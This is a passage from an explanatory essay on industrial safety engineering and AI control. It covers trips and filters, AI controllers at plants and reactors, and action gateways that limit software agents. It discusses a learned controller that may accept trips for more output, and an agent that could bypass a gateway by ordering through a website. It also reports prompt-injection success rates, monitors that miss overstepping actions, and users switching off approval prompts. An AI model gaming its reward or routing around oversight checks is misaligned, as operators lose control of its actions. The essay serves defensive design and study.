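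After the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators that staff could connect if the fixed equipment failed. The response again relies on people, but they have hours instead of seconds to act and can rehearse the task.

### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that calculations of component reliability miss an important class of accidents. A plant can be dangerous even when every part reliably does what its specification requires, because a specification may be wrong or the parts may interact badly.

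One of Leveson's examples is a computer-controlled batch reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm. The computer had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held the water at a low flow. Although no part of the control system had broken, the reactor overheated and discharged its contents through the relief valve.

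The example tank could suffer a similar accident. Suppose a control loop regulates the feed and the safety system closes a separate shut-off valve upstream. The loop then measures no flow and keeps opening its own valve. When someone resets the trip, feed rushes into the tank through the fully open control valve. This hazard would not change the PFD calculated for the trip.

Leveson's alternative, called STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts map who or what controls each part of the system, including operators, managers and regulators. For each command, they then ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short. Analysts who asked these questions about "reopen the feed" would be led fairly directly to the surge after a reset. They could also have found the problem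 with the closing signal in Unit 1 at Fukushima this way.

Functional safety engineers, who work with IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, can reply that the PFD was never meant to cover such errors, which the standards leave to hazard studies and independent assessment. A HAZOP can also find hazards that don't involve a broken part, and a careful team could identify "more flow" after a reset as a deviation. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a SIL is only a number. But nobody can measure how well these studies and assessments work, and the HSE study, despite its faults, found more problems in specifications than anywhere else.

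A high-temperature trip acts whether the heat comes from a jammed valve, a software error or two controllers working against each other. Nobody has to foresee the interaction, as long as it affects a variable the trip measures, and does so early enough for the shutdown to work. In the English reactor, an independent trip that opened the cooling fully might well have prevented the discharge. In some serious accidents, however, the plant's limits did not cover what went wrong. Chernobyl had no trip on the number of rods in the core, and the Torrance refinery had set no limits for its standby mode.

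The two sides also disagree about the value of estimating how often failures will occur. STPA identifies dangerous commands but does not estimate their frequency, so a company cannot use it to decide whether it needs one shut-off valve or two. Leveson considers many such estimates misleading, particularly for software, which does not wear out but fails in situations its designers got wrong. The difficulty Liu and colleagues report with digital systems supports that doubt. For valves, however, the Norwegian tests show that failure rates can be measured and that the usual assumptions are roughly right.

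Many accidents, including those at Rotterdam and Buncefield, involve both a broken part and a bad interaction. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry research body, has combined STPA and fault trees in HAZCADS, a method for digital equipment at nuclear plants. Analysts use STPA to find dangerous commands and fault trees to work out which matter most.

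## AI controllers inside plant limits

A plant can add an AI controller without altering its safety instrumented system. The AI makes decisions that an operator or an ordinary control loop used to make, and the trip settings stay the same. Companies have added conventional optimisers in this way for decades, and their experience suggests that trips can activate more often even when their settings have not changed.

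### Running closer to the edge

A plant is usually most profitable when it runs at one of its limits. A furnace processes the most oil at its hottest permitted tube temperature, and a distillation column uses the least steam when its product only just meets the purity specification. Many refineries and chemical plants use model predictive control to run at these limits. The controller has a model, fitted to plant data, of how each valve affects each temperature, pressure and flow. Every minute or so it takes new readings, predicts how the plant will behave over the next hour or more, finds the most profitable series of moves that stays within limits set by engineers, and sends only the first move to the ordinary control loops.

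Suppose that a vessel produces more at higher pressure and trips at 110 bar. The pressure varies around its average, and if the variation follows a normal distribution, the expected number of trips a year is roughly

N × e^(−k²/2)

where N is the number of times a year that the pressure rises through its average, and k is the number of standard deviations between the average and the trip setting. If the pressure rises through its average every ten minutes, N is about 52,600.

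| Control | Average | Standard deviation | k | Trips from ordinary variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 100 bar | 2 bar | 5 | Once in 5 years |
| Optimiser | 105 bar | 1 bar | 5 | Once in 5 years |
| Optimiser, pushed further | 106 bar | 1 bar | 4 | 18 a year |

The optimiser halves the variation, so the company can raise the average to 105 bar without causing more trips from ordinary variation. Raising it to 106 bar would multiply those trips by about 90.

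Even running at 105 bar reduces safety somewhat, because equipment faults don't shrink when the ordinary variation does. Suppose that once a year a pump fault raises the pressure by 6 bar. The pressure peaks near 106 bar if it starts at 100, which causes no trip, but it reaches the trip setting if it starts at 105. Demands rise from one in five years to about 1.2 a year, and with the earlier valve's PFD of 0.0088, the expected time between accidents falls from about 570 years to about 95. If a different fault raises the pressure by 1 bar a minute, the operator has 5 minutes before the trip instead of 10.

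A good optimiser also prevents some upsets, so the demand rate may fall overall. The company has to check whether it does, since the hazard study probably assumed the old operating point. A learned controller needs the same check, which is harder because the margin it keeps from a limit may not be written down anywhere. If its training rewards output and penalises each trip, it may learn to accept a few trips in exchange for more output.

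### A distillation column in Japan

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, often in a simulator at first, and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. Yokogawa, a Japanese control-system supplier, developed a reinforcement learning algorithm with the research university NAIST in 2018. The algorithm later controlled a distillation column at the chemical company JSR for 840 hours (35 days), according to Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant*.

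JSR's synthetic rubber business has since become ENEOS Materials. In March 2023 the company and its supplier, Yokogawa, announced in a joint release that the AI had been formally adopted after controlling the column for almost a year (Yokogawa, 2023). The AI is used in purifying butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber (Control Global, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*). It has to keep the product within specification and the liquid levels steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Experienced staff used to do this by hand or with conventional controllers (Turbomachinery Magazine, *Yokogawa's AI Implemented at ENEOS Materials Chemical Facility*).

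The AI operates only two valves and remains in routine use, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Yokogawa and its customer, ENEOS Materials, credit it with eliminating off-specification product and cutting steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40%. That comparison is with manual control, so any good automatic controller might have achieved some of the saving. The figures also come from the companies themselves, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage. The best evidence in the AI's favour is its continued use by ENEOS Materials, which has to sell the product.

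The companies' accounts do not make clear which trips and limits the AI could not affect. One comment in Digital Refining welcomes the integration of production and safety "into one system", which could mean anything from a shared network to a shared logic unit. The risk of common-cause failures depends heavily on which it is. Yokogawa also modified the AI's model using operating data from ENEOS Materials. Such a revision can change how the column behaves near its limits, so it should get the same management-of-change review as a new control program.

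### AI agents in a petrochemical control room

In June 2026 the American supplier Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, a control platform that it had demonstrated at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), the platform's AI agents detect abnormal situations early and act on the operator's behalf to resolve them. Borouge's chief operating officer, Hasan Karam, called it the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations, though ENEOS Materials may also have a claim to being first.

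This was a proof of concept, and Borouge plans further work before deciding how widely to use the technology. The announcement describes potentially significant efficiency gains but gives no measured results, trial length, or list of the limits that stayed outside the agents' control.

Unlike the Japanese controller, the Ruwais agents respond to abnormal situations, which is normally the operators' job. The operators' response often earns the tenfold credit in a risk calculation. If an agent responds through the control system instead, the company can no longer treat that response as independent of the control system. It could keep the operators' credit only by showing that they still have enough time to step in after the agent fails.

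Honeywell expects the platform to widen each operator's responsibilities and to help less experienced staff run a plant. Both changes would make it harder to justify crediting the operator as a safeguard. An operator with more equipment to watch and less practice at handling upsets would receive only the problems the AI could not solve, probably several minutes after they began.

### A reactor with an extra rod

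Researchers have published much more detail about an AI test on PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced on 13 July that a control system linking the reactor to high-performance computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia had adjusted the reactor's power in real time. The team first used a conventional digital control loop and then added a reinforcement learning model. The system moved an auxiliary rod to smooth out small power fluctuations, and nobody at the reactor had to move a control rod by hand.

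*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the design that keeps the AI away from the reactor's own controls. Readings leave the reactor's control network through a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction. Commands go to a separate test rig with its own controller and motor in the reactor pool. The motor moves a rod containing indium foils, which displaces water and slightly changes the nuclear reaction. PUR-1's three control rods and its safety system are on the other side of the diode from the AI.

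The AI can therefore do little harm, even if its software fails completely. At worst it can move one weak rod the wrong way, and the reactor's instruments would detect the change in power. Chris Ritter, who directs scientific computing and AI at the Idaho laboratory, said that the reactor's safety controls "always have the final say in this experiment". One of Purdue's controllers, which uses model predictive control, also has software limits on reactor power, the change in reactivity and how fast power may change.

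Timing is also a constraint. PUR-1's control cycle lasts about a second, and Theos and colleagues require reading, calculation and command all to fit within it. In their tests of encrypted communication, sending up to 2,000 signals took 390 milliseconds on average. If the command took as long to travel back, about 220 milliseconds would remain for the calculation. They also tested controllers while the network was losing bursts of data, and built an estimator that predicts the reactor's state until readings return.

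Mistakes in such a test do less harm at a small reactor. PUR-1 is licensed to run continuously at no more than 10 kilowatts, according to *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025). Under the earlier formula for heat after a scram, its fuel would give off at most about 600 watts after one second, less than a toaster. The pool water cools the fuel by natural circulation, so the reactor stays safe after a scram without the pumps that Fukushima's reactors needed.

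Neither the laboratory nor Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) reports how long the test ran or how steadily the AI held the reactor's power. A commercial reactor that followed grid demand would need much stronger controls than the auxiliary rod. An AI operating them could cause larger upsets, and the plant would depend more on its trips.

Some researchers are studying that harder problem in simulation. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2025), a learned controller adds its signal to that of a conventional feedback loop. The combined controller performed well when the learned signal disappeared, but less well when the signal stuck at one value, as a faulty thermometer's reading can. In both cases, the conventional loop kept the plant stable and eventually returned it to a steady state, correcting for the AI's failure as it would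 for an ordinary disturbance.

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), Lee, Roy and colleagues trained a small language model to choose control-rod movements for a simulated reactor. The model came within 1% of the target power in 6% of runs when trained on 1,000 examples, and in 92% when trained on 100,000. With the larger training set, it also no longer missed by more than 10%. If none of 2,000 test runs had such a miss, the true rate of these misses is no more than 0.15%, by the 95% confidence test used earlier. That bound applies only to normal simulated conditions with working sensors. Lee and colleagues therefore propose using the model as one component of a larger system of monitoring and protection.

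### AI agents at particle accelerators

Some scientific facilities already let language-model agents operate large machines. The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, and the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago are accelerators that produce intense X-rays for dozens of experiments at once. A bad command there is more likely to damage equipment or waste beam time than to release something toxic. At Berkeley, any interruption of the beam wastes at least half an hour.

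*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent connected to the Berkeley control system, which has more than 230,000 channels. A user asked it in plain English to open and close a set of magnets while measuring the size of the beam. The agent looked up three days of records to find each magnet's range and wrote a script to move the magnet through 30 positions and back. It ran the script and plotted the results. The measurement still took about an hour, but preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours.

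The agent can read data freely, but an operator has to approve anything that writes to the control system. Because the agent works through scripts, the operator seems to approve a whole sequence of movements at once instead of each one separately. The operator can inspect the plan and the code in advance, and the system keeps both, with the results, for later review. The control system still applies the same safety constraints to the agent as to human operators.

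In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) at the Advanced Photon Source recommend treating an agent as a fallible operator. They do not count written instructions to the agent as a safety boundary, because the model may misread them. They want limits on movement, speed and exposure set in the equipment's firmware or control layer wherever possible, and in fixed tool code otherwise. A request outside the limits should fail before it reaches the hardware. The machine's protection systems and an operator's override take precedence over the agent.

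In one of their tools, the interlock follows from the way the control program works. The program that runs experiments has a single slot for operations that move equipment. A scan occupies that slot, so during a scan an agent may read a sensor, but the program refuses any command to move a motor. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the interlock does not stop an operator who moves the motor directly or a second program that bypasses the slot. They also note that the tool does not ask a person for approval, so an agent whose own software lacks that step would move hardware without review.

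The accelerator itself is harder to divide up, because every experiment depends on the same beam and a few million channels belong to one control system. Most of the agents' work there is read-only. One agent traced an unwanted 60 Hz motion of the beam to a family of magnets, and found one power supply that was much worse than its neighbours. Where agents may write, the software checks each command against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each channel. Agents currently write only for well-defined measurement procedures, such as a magnet scan in the injector. There is no method yet for resolving conflicts between two agents adjusting the same subsystem, but this has not caused practical problems because agents have so little write access.

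Neither group reports how often a limit has stopped an agent. That number would be the nearest equivalent to a plant's demand rate and would help other facilities judge how much they rely on the limits.

### Safety filters

A fixed limit on each command can be too crude for a physical process. Fully opening an inlet valve may be harmless when a tank is nearly empty but dangerous when it is nearly full. A safety filter therefore checks each command against the current state of the process and corrects it if necessary. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for automated laboratories, gives the mathematics for such a filter.

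The designer first defines a function h(x), where x is the state of the process. The function is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary. For a tank with a limit of 10 m, h is simply 10 minus the level in metres. The filter then allows only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

which means that h may fall no faster than α times its present value. With α = 0.1 per minute and a level of 9 m, h is 1 m, so the level may rise by at most 0.1 m per minute. The permitted rate shrinks as the tank fills:

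| Level | h | Fastest permitted rise | Earliest time to reach this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.10 m per minute | Start |
| 9.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.05 m per minute | 7 minutes |
| 9.9 m | 0.1 m | 0.01 m per minute | 23 minutes |
| 10.0 m | 0 | None | Never |

If the AI always requests the fastest allowed rise, the level after t minutes is 10 − e^(−0.1t), which approaches 10 m without reaching it. A larger α lets the AI raise the level faster until it is close to the limit, but requires the valves to respond faster.

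To apply the rule, the filter has to predict what a command will do. Suppose the tank has a cross-section of 20 m² and 3 m³ flows out every minute. The AI commands an inflow of 8 m³ per minute, which would raise the level by (8 − 3)/20 = 0.25 m per minute. At 9 m the filter may allow only 0.1 m per minute, so it reduces the inflow to 3 + 20 × 0.1 = 5 m³ per minute. It would have passed a command for 4 m³ per minute unchanged. In general, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the AI's original command.

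This is gentler than a trip because the process keeps running and the filter removes only the unsafe part of the AI's command. But it relies on the model of the tank. Suppose a partial blockage has cut the outflow to 1 m³ per minute, but the filter is still set for 3. At 9 m it allows an inflow of 5 m³ per minute, and the level rises by 0.2 m per minute, twice the permitted rate. At 10 m it would still allow 3 m³ per minute in while only 1 m³ flowed out. Starting from 9 m, the level passes the 10 m limit after about 7 minutes, even though the filter has applied its rule correctly throughout.

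In the same situation, a trip set at 9.7 m would close the inlet after a little over 4 minutes. While it operates, the trip needs only a working level sensor and a valve that closes, not a model of the process. Engineers use a model to choose the setting, but they can do this beforehand, with pessimistic assumptions and time for someone else to check.

The filter and the trip work well together if the filter's limit is below the trip's. With the filter's limit at 10 m and the trip at 9.7 m, an AI filling the tank could reach the trip in 12 minutes without exceeding the filter's limit. Lowering the filter's limit to 9.5 m would keep the AI from causing needless trips. The trip still needs its own level sensor, and a filter that runs in the control system can be credited with no more than the usual tenfold risk reduction.

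A filter may be unable to satisfy several limits at once. Each limit has its own h, and a command has to satisfy all of them. If the only way to keep one tank from overfilling is to overfill the next, no command is permitted and the plant has to shut down. *Safe-SDL* also points out that laboratories issue commands in discrete steps, so conditions can drift between the check and the action. It proposes locking the equipment, simulating the step and checking the result against the limits before carrying it out. The proposal draws on existing laboratory software but does not report how filters performed in long-term use.

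Other designs check predictions similarly. Chatzidakis (2026), who leads the Purdue work, describes a version in which fixed rules first narrow the AI's choice of actions. One program then forecasts the result of each remaining action, and another scores the forecasts and rules out any action whose forecast exceeds a safety constraint. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025), a separate program called a reference governor checks the power levels chosen by a learned controller before they go to the plant as set points. Both designs depend on forecasts, so the plant still needs a trip.

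### What the security agencies advise

In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published non-binding guidance for critical infrastructure operators on AI in industrial control. The FBI, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom joined them.

Its clearest statement is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The agencies' main reason is reliability, since a model can invent plausible but false data. They also note that developers usually build some randomness into a model's output, so the same input can produce different responses. That would weaken any proof test, because one correct response would be little evidence that the next would also be correct.

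For other kinds of AI, the agencies advise limiting active control without a human in the loop. The guidance also suggests using safety thresholds, independent sensors or changes in the plant's state to bring in a person when needed. This is more practical than taking the advice literally, which would rule out much of what the Japanese controller does, since nobody could usefully approve every small valve movement for a year. The plant should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, and its owners should decide beforehand how poor the AI's performance may get before that happens.

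The fallback works only if people can still run the plant. The agencies warn that relying heavily on AI can erode manual skills, and recommend training staff to check its output against other instruments. They also want companies to add possible AI failures to their safety procedures and to log the AI's decisions under a separate identity, so investigators can distinguish them from an operator's decisions.

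### Standards for AI in safety functions

A company that wanted to put AI inside the safety system itself would find few standards to certify it against. The agencies say that international AI standards mostly address office computing and that AI may not meet plants' safety standards. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct software faults in functions of SIL 2 or higher. The next edition will mostly refer to outside guidance on AI.

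The main guidance of this kind is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It offers advice but sets no requirements. The committees behind it have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set requirements. The 2024 report classifies AI partly by its role. The most demanding case is an AI that makes decisions within a safety function. Less demanding cases include AI tools that engineers use only while developing a safety system, and AI that has no safety function but could still affect one indirectly. In the least demanding case, separation and other limits prevent the AI from affecting safety at all.

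PUR-1 is close to the least demanding case because its rod is weak and its data link is one-way. A learned controller on a working distillation column is more likely to have an indirect effect, by changing how often the process reaches a trip setting. The company can leave the trip as it is, but it should count the demands on it after installing the AI and compare them with the number in the hazard study. If demands have become more frequent, the company can move the AI's operating limits further from the trip setting or fit a more reliable safety function.

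## Limits on AI agents that act through software

An agent that sends messages, spends money or changes files has no temperature or pressure that could trigger a trip. But it produces tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool, such as "send payment", and fill in its arguments, such as the amount and the recipient. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Progent* that these calls are the natural place to enforce limits, because all of an agent's outside effects pass through them. Software outside the model, called an action gateway, can check each call against fixed rules before the call takes effect. This gateway is the closest counterpart to a plant's safety function.

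A gateway works more like a permissive interlock than a trip, since it withholds permission for one action and leaves the agent running. A company can add a trip by having the gateway suspend the agent after it has refused, say, three actions in an hour, until a person has found the cause.

### From request to action

In *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), the gateway checks the agent's request against the order's owner and status in the company's own database. It gives no weight to a statement from the agent that the customer has already agreed. A safety instrumented system similarly has its own thermometer so that it can check the temperature independently.

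The gateway then compares the request with its rules. For an agent that handles files and email, they might look like this:

| Check | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Tool | The agent may read and move files but not delete them |
| Arguments | Only files in the project folder |
| Amount | At most 20 files in one request |
| Rate | At most 30 emails an hour |
| Destination | Only addresses inside the company |

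The gateway allows the request, refuses it, or holds it for a person to approve. If a request is held, the amount or recipient may change between the approval and the action. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a permit that covers one fully specified action and works once. Their gateway issues no permit if a required piece of evidence is missing, out of date or contradicted by another. In each of 100 trials with a simulated money transfer, 32 processes tried to use the same permit at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded.

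A gateway has to log each action both before and after it happens. Suppose a payment request times out and nobody knows whether the bank received it. If the gateway logs only completed payments, the agent could try again and pay twice. The gateway that Sankar and colleagues built records a reservation before the tool runs and keeps it while the outcome is unknown.

Finally, the gateway must refuse actions if it fails, much as a spring closes the example tank's feed valve when the power fails. This is easy to get wrong in software. For example, a rule might allow an order unless the supplier is on a blocked list. If the list fails to load, a carelessly written program finds no match and allows the order. The program has to check that the list has loaded, and refuse the order if it hasn't.

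### A purchasing agent

Suppose that an office lets an agent buy supplies. The gateway permits orders of up to $500 from approved suppliers, with a daily total of up to $2,000. It holds larger orders for a manager and refuses anything else outside the limits. One day's log might read:

| Time | Request | Already spent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | Paper, $420 | $0 | Allowed |
| 9:40 | Desk, $650 | $420 | Held for a manager, who declines |
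| 10:15 | Cables, $90, supplier not on the list | $420 | Refused |
| 11:30 | Toner, $480 | $420 | Allowed |
| 14:00 | Headsets, $500 | $900 | Allowed |
| 15:20 | Lamps, $450 | $1,400 | Allowed |
| 16:10 | Coffee, $200 | $1,850 | Refused: the total would reach $2,050 |

The daily cap works only if the gateway counts orders in progress. If the requests for lamps and coffee had arrived together, each would have passed, because $1,400 plus either amount is below $2,000. The gateway has to reserve the $450 before it checks the $200.

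Now suppose nobody enters toner deliveries in the stock record, so it stays at zero. The agent checks the record four times a day and orders a $480 batch each time. Every order is below $500, the supplier is on the list, and the day's total is $1,920. After 30 days the office has bought 120 batches of toner for $57,600. The gateway has applied every rule correctly, and the agent, like the controller with the stuck thermometer, has responded sensibly to a false reading.

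The caps still put a ceiling on the loss, which is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before someone looks:

$2,000 × 30 days = $60,000

A weekly review would lower the ceiling to $14,000. A monthly cap of $5,000 would stop the toner orders on the third day, after $4,800. A limit of three batches of toner a month would stop them on the first day, after $1,440, but someone would have to think of that limit beforehand, as in a HAZOP.

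Totals do not help when the harm comes from how the steps combine. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that puts the results in a budget report, and a sales agent that emails the report to a customer. Each step is ordinary, but together they send private pay data outside the company. The paper's gateway sits in front of all the agents, records values from protected sources, and checks later messages for them.

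On 1,220 recorded agent actions, this gateway caught 96.6% of the unsafe ones and wrongly interfered with 2.0% of the safe ones. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 safe actions a day would face about ten spurious stops daily. A 3.4% miss rate would fall within SIL 1 if the test cases were typical of real demands, but a benchmark cannot establish that they are.

### Three systems and their test results

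*AgentSpec*, *Progent* and *LEANGUARD* show how researchers write such rules and how well the rules work. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user. The agent sends the money straight away if Bob is the user's son, but asks the user first if Bob is a new colleague. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or tell the model to reconsider.

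In *Progent*, each rule allows or forbids a tool for certain arguments. Rules that forbid are checked first, and the gateway blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones did not. If they would, the change needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect at once.

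*LEANGUARD* adds rules that depend on earlier events. An agent may exchange a customer's goods only if it has read the order's status, the customer has confirmed that exact exchange, and the order has not been exchanged before. Sankar and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that their gateway allows only what the rules allow. The proof does not show that the rules themselves are right. A language model drafted them from the written policies, and people corrected them by hand. A mistake in the rules would be a systematic failure, which a PFD leaves out.

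Several of the tests involve prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent harmful instructions directly or plants them in an email or web page that the agent reads.

| System and test | Harm without the gateway | Harm with it | Useful tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSpec*, robot tasks in ten hazard categories | 0% to 79% of dangerous tasks completed, by category | None | 58.6%, 54.3% |
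| *Progent*, office and banking tasks (AgentDojo) | 39.9% of attacks succeed | 1.0% | Little change |
| *Progent*, ten kinds of agent (ASB) | 70.3% of attacks succeed | 3.9% | Little change |
| *LEANGUARD*, customer service (τ²-bench) | At least 33 forbidden calls | None | 72.7%, 70.9% |
| *LEANGUARD*, direct attacks in seven fields (DTap) | 57.9% succeed | 5.9% | 53.1%, 12.5% |

Wang and colleagues also tested agents that write and run code, and report stopping over 90% of unsafe runs. Their counts by category show 333 of 422 programs flagged, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's 58 programs turned out not to contain the flaw. Reviewers let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run because they could do no harm, so about one alarm in six was false. The researchers wrote the rules from the test set's own descriptions of the risks, so the results show that the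 language can express such limits but give little evidence about hazards that nobody has described.

Rules written by a language model did slightly worse, catching 87% of the risky code. Some rules covered only the sensitive files given as examples. For the robot, a rule meant to stop dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

Checking an agent's actions against rules usually adds little delay. In *AgentSpec* a check takes about 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents take 10 to 25 seconds over a task. The delay becomes serious only when a check has to wait for a person or call another model. *NOMOS* (2026) avoids these model calls by using a model in advance to turn a written policy into fixed rules. On airline tasks its gateway made no model calls while running, compared with 347 for a checker that used a model for each decision, and agents completed about as many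 tasks with either.

### What refusals cost

The fall from 53.1% to 12.5% in the last row of the table mostly reflects the limits the researchers chose, which let the agents read records but not change them. An operating envelope that excludes actions a task requires will block the task as well as attacks. Half of the lost tasks were medical cases in which the gateway blocked patient registration, and most of the others also required changes. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, agents completed 75% of them with or without the gateway, while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

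Customer service is a fairer test because the rules allowed agents to do the work. The drop in task completion depended partly on how the gateway refused a call. Completion fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gateway returned only a notice that the call had not run. When the notice also included the broken rule and a hint, completion was 70.9%, which is not a statistically significant drop from 72.7%. Agents without the hint often sent the same request again. One small model made 271 blocked requests for 141 different actions.

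A refusal can also come too late. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and the gateway then blocks the refund, the customer has neither the ticket nor the money. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the agent's whole plan against the rules before its first action, and then checks every call. If the gateway blocks a call, the agent can look in the plan for another permitted route. On 207 tasks, the agents broke no rules and completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best alternative, which followed the rules in at most 93% of cases.

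Other results on the benefit are mixed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that fixed checks can raise task completion, because they block mistakes that would corrupt a database unnoticed and make the task impossible to finish. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from the gates it measured on τ²-bench. When Sankar and colleagues tried *Progent* on the same benchmark, forbidden calls took effect in 2.6% of conversations, compared with 2.0% without a gateway, a difference that could easily be chance. *Progent* does well against planted instructions, but most of the calls it missed here broke rules about order or current status, such as acting on a phone line before identifying the customer. So a low attack rate on one benchmark is weak evidence that a gateway will enforce a different company's rules.

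None of these gateways can stop harm contained in the agent's messages to the user. In customer-service and travel tests, attacks that needed no tool still succeeded 30% of the time with *LEANGUARD*, compared with 41% without it.

### Actions that nobody can undo

If the purchasing agent moves a file to the wrong folder, someone can find the mistake in the log and move the file back. Checking afterwards can't undo a permanent deletion or recover a payment that the bank will not return, so the gateway has to stop these mistakes before they happen. Chen and colleagues therefore give stricter treatment to payments, purchases, deletions, uploads, resets and changes to safety settings.

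In *LEANGUARD*'s template for the DTap tests, a sensitive action needs a confirmation that is no more than ten minutes old, covers only that action and can be used only once. Publishing something or placing an order also needs a second party to approve the exact content. The template prohibits eight operations, whoever confirms them. They include turning off security controls, exporting passwords or keys, and erasing audit logs.

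Sometimes the company can make the action reversible instead. The gateway can keep an email in the outbox for ten minutes, replace "delete" with "move to the bin for 30 days", or choose suppliers that accept cancellations until the next morning. A manager who reads the log every evening could then cancel that day's toner order. This adds some delay, but gives people time to check without holding up every order.

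Careful review of every irreversible action is practical if such actions are rare. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled from its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 calls a day would need about eight reviews a day. The share would be far higher for a purchasing agent, which is a reason to cap its purchases as well as review them.

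### Approval by habit

Holding a request for approval protects nothing if the person approves it without reading it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. But someone who refuses only one prompt in fourteen has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous, much like a plant operator whose alarms are usually false.

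Users can also turn off the approval prompts. In the same 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. This is the closest equivalent to bypassing a plant interlock, though it isn't always reckless. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some had probably switched from approving each step to watching the work, which helps only if they can step in before an irreversible action.

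More prompts would probably make the habit worse, and developers have tried to ask less often. Anthropic said in 2025 that confining Claude Code to chosen folders and network addresses had cut prompts by 84% in its own use. This replaces many small decisions with one fixed limit. In 2026 Anthropic added a mode in which a second model checks each action. The second model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

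In *Progent*, only 6% of the proposed rule changes on AgentDojo widened the agent's permissions and so needed approval. Shi and colleagues ran their main tests as if the user approved all of them, and attacks still succeeded only 1.0% of the time. With a careful reviewer, who would never allow transfers to arbitrary recipients, none succeeded. In both cases the fixed rules, rather than the user's review, prevented most attacks, which is appropriate for a system whose users may be tired or in a hurry.

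A company that relies on approvals should test whether its approvers catch anything. It could occasionally insert a harmless request that breaks the rules and count how many approvers refuse it, much as a plant proof-tests a valve. Without such a test, it has no good basis for assuming that approvals cut risk tenfold, as plants assume for a trained operator. A mode that skips approval prompts should expire automatically and leave a log entry, like the timed bypass in Rotterdam, and it should never switch off the gateway's caps.

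### A safety claim with stated limits

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, distinguish several kinds of claim that such a case can make about AI. Some concern what a model is able to do, and others concern the constraints around it. For the purchasing agent, a claim of the second kind might read:

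As long as every order passes through the gateway and the supplier list is correct, the agent cannot commit more than $2,000 in a day without a manager's approval, or order from a supplier not on the list.

The claim does not cover whether the office needs the toner. Showing that it does would require evidence about the agent's judgement, which is much harder to get. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on testing agents and concludes that goals such as "use tools safely" can only be partly specified. It recommends explicit bounds on what the agent may do, checks while it runs, and tests of realistic scenarios.

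Much of the protection depends on the opening conditions. An agent that also knows the company's card number could bypass the gateway by ordering through a website. Similarly, the proof by Sankar and colleagues holds only if every consequential call passes through the gateway and the database returns correct facts. An assessor therefore has to look for other routes to the same action, and check who can edit the supplier list, before reading any test results.

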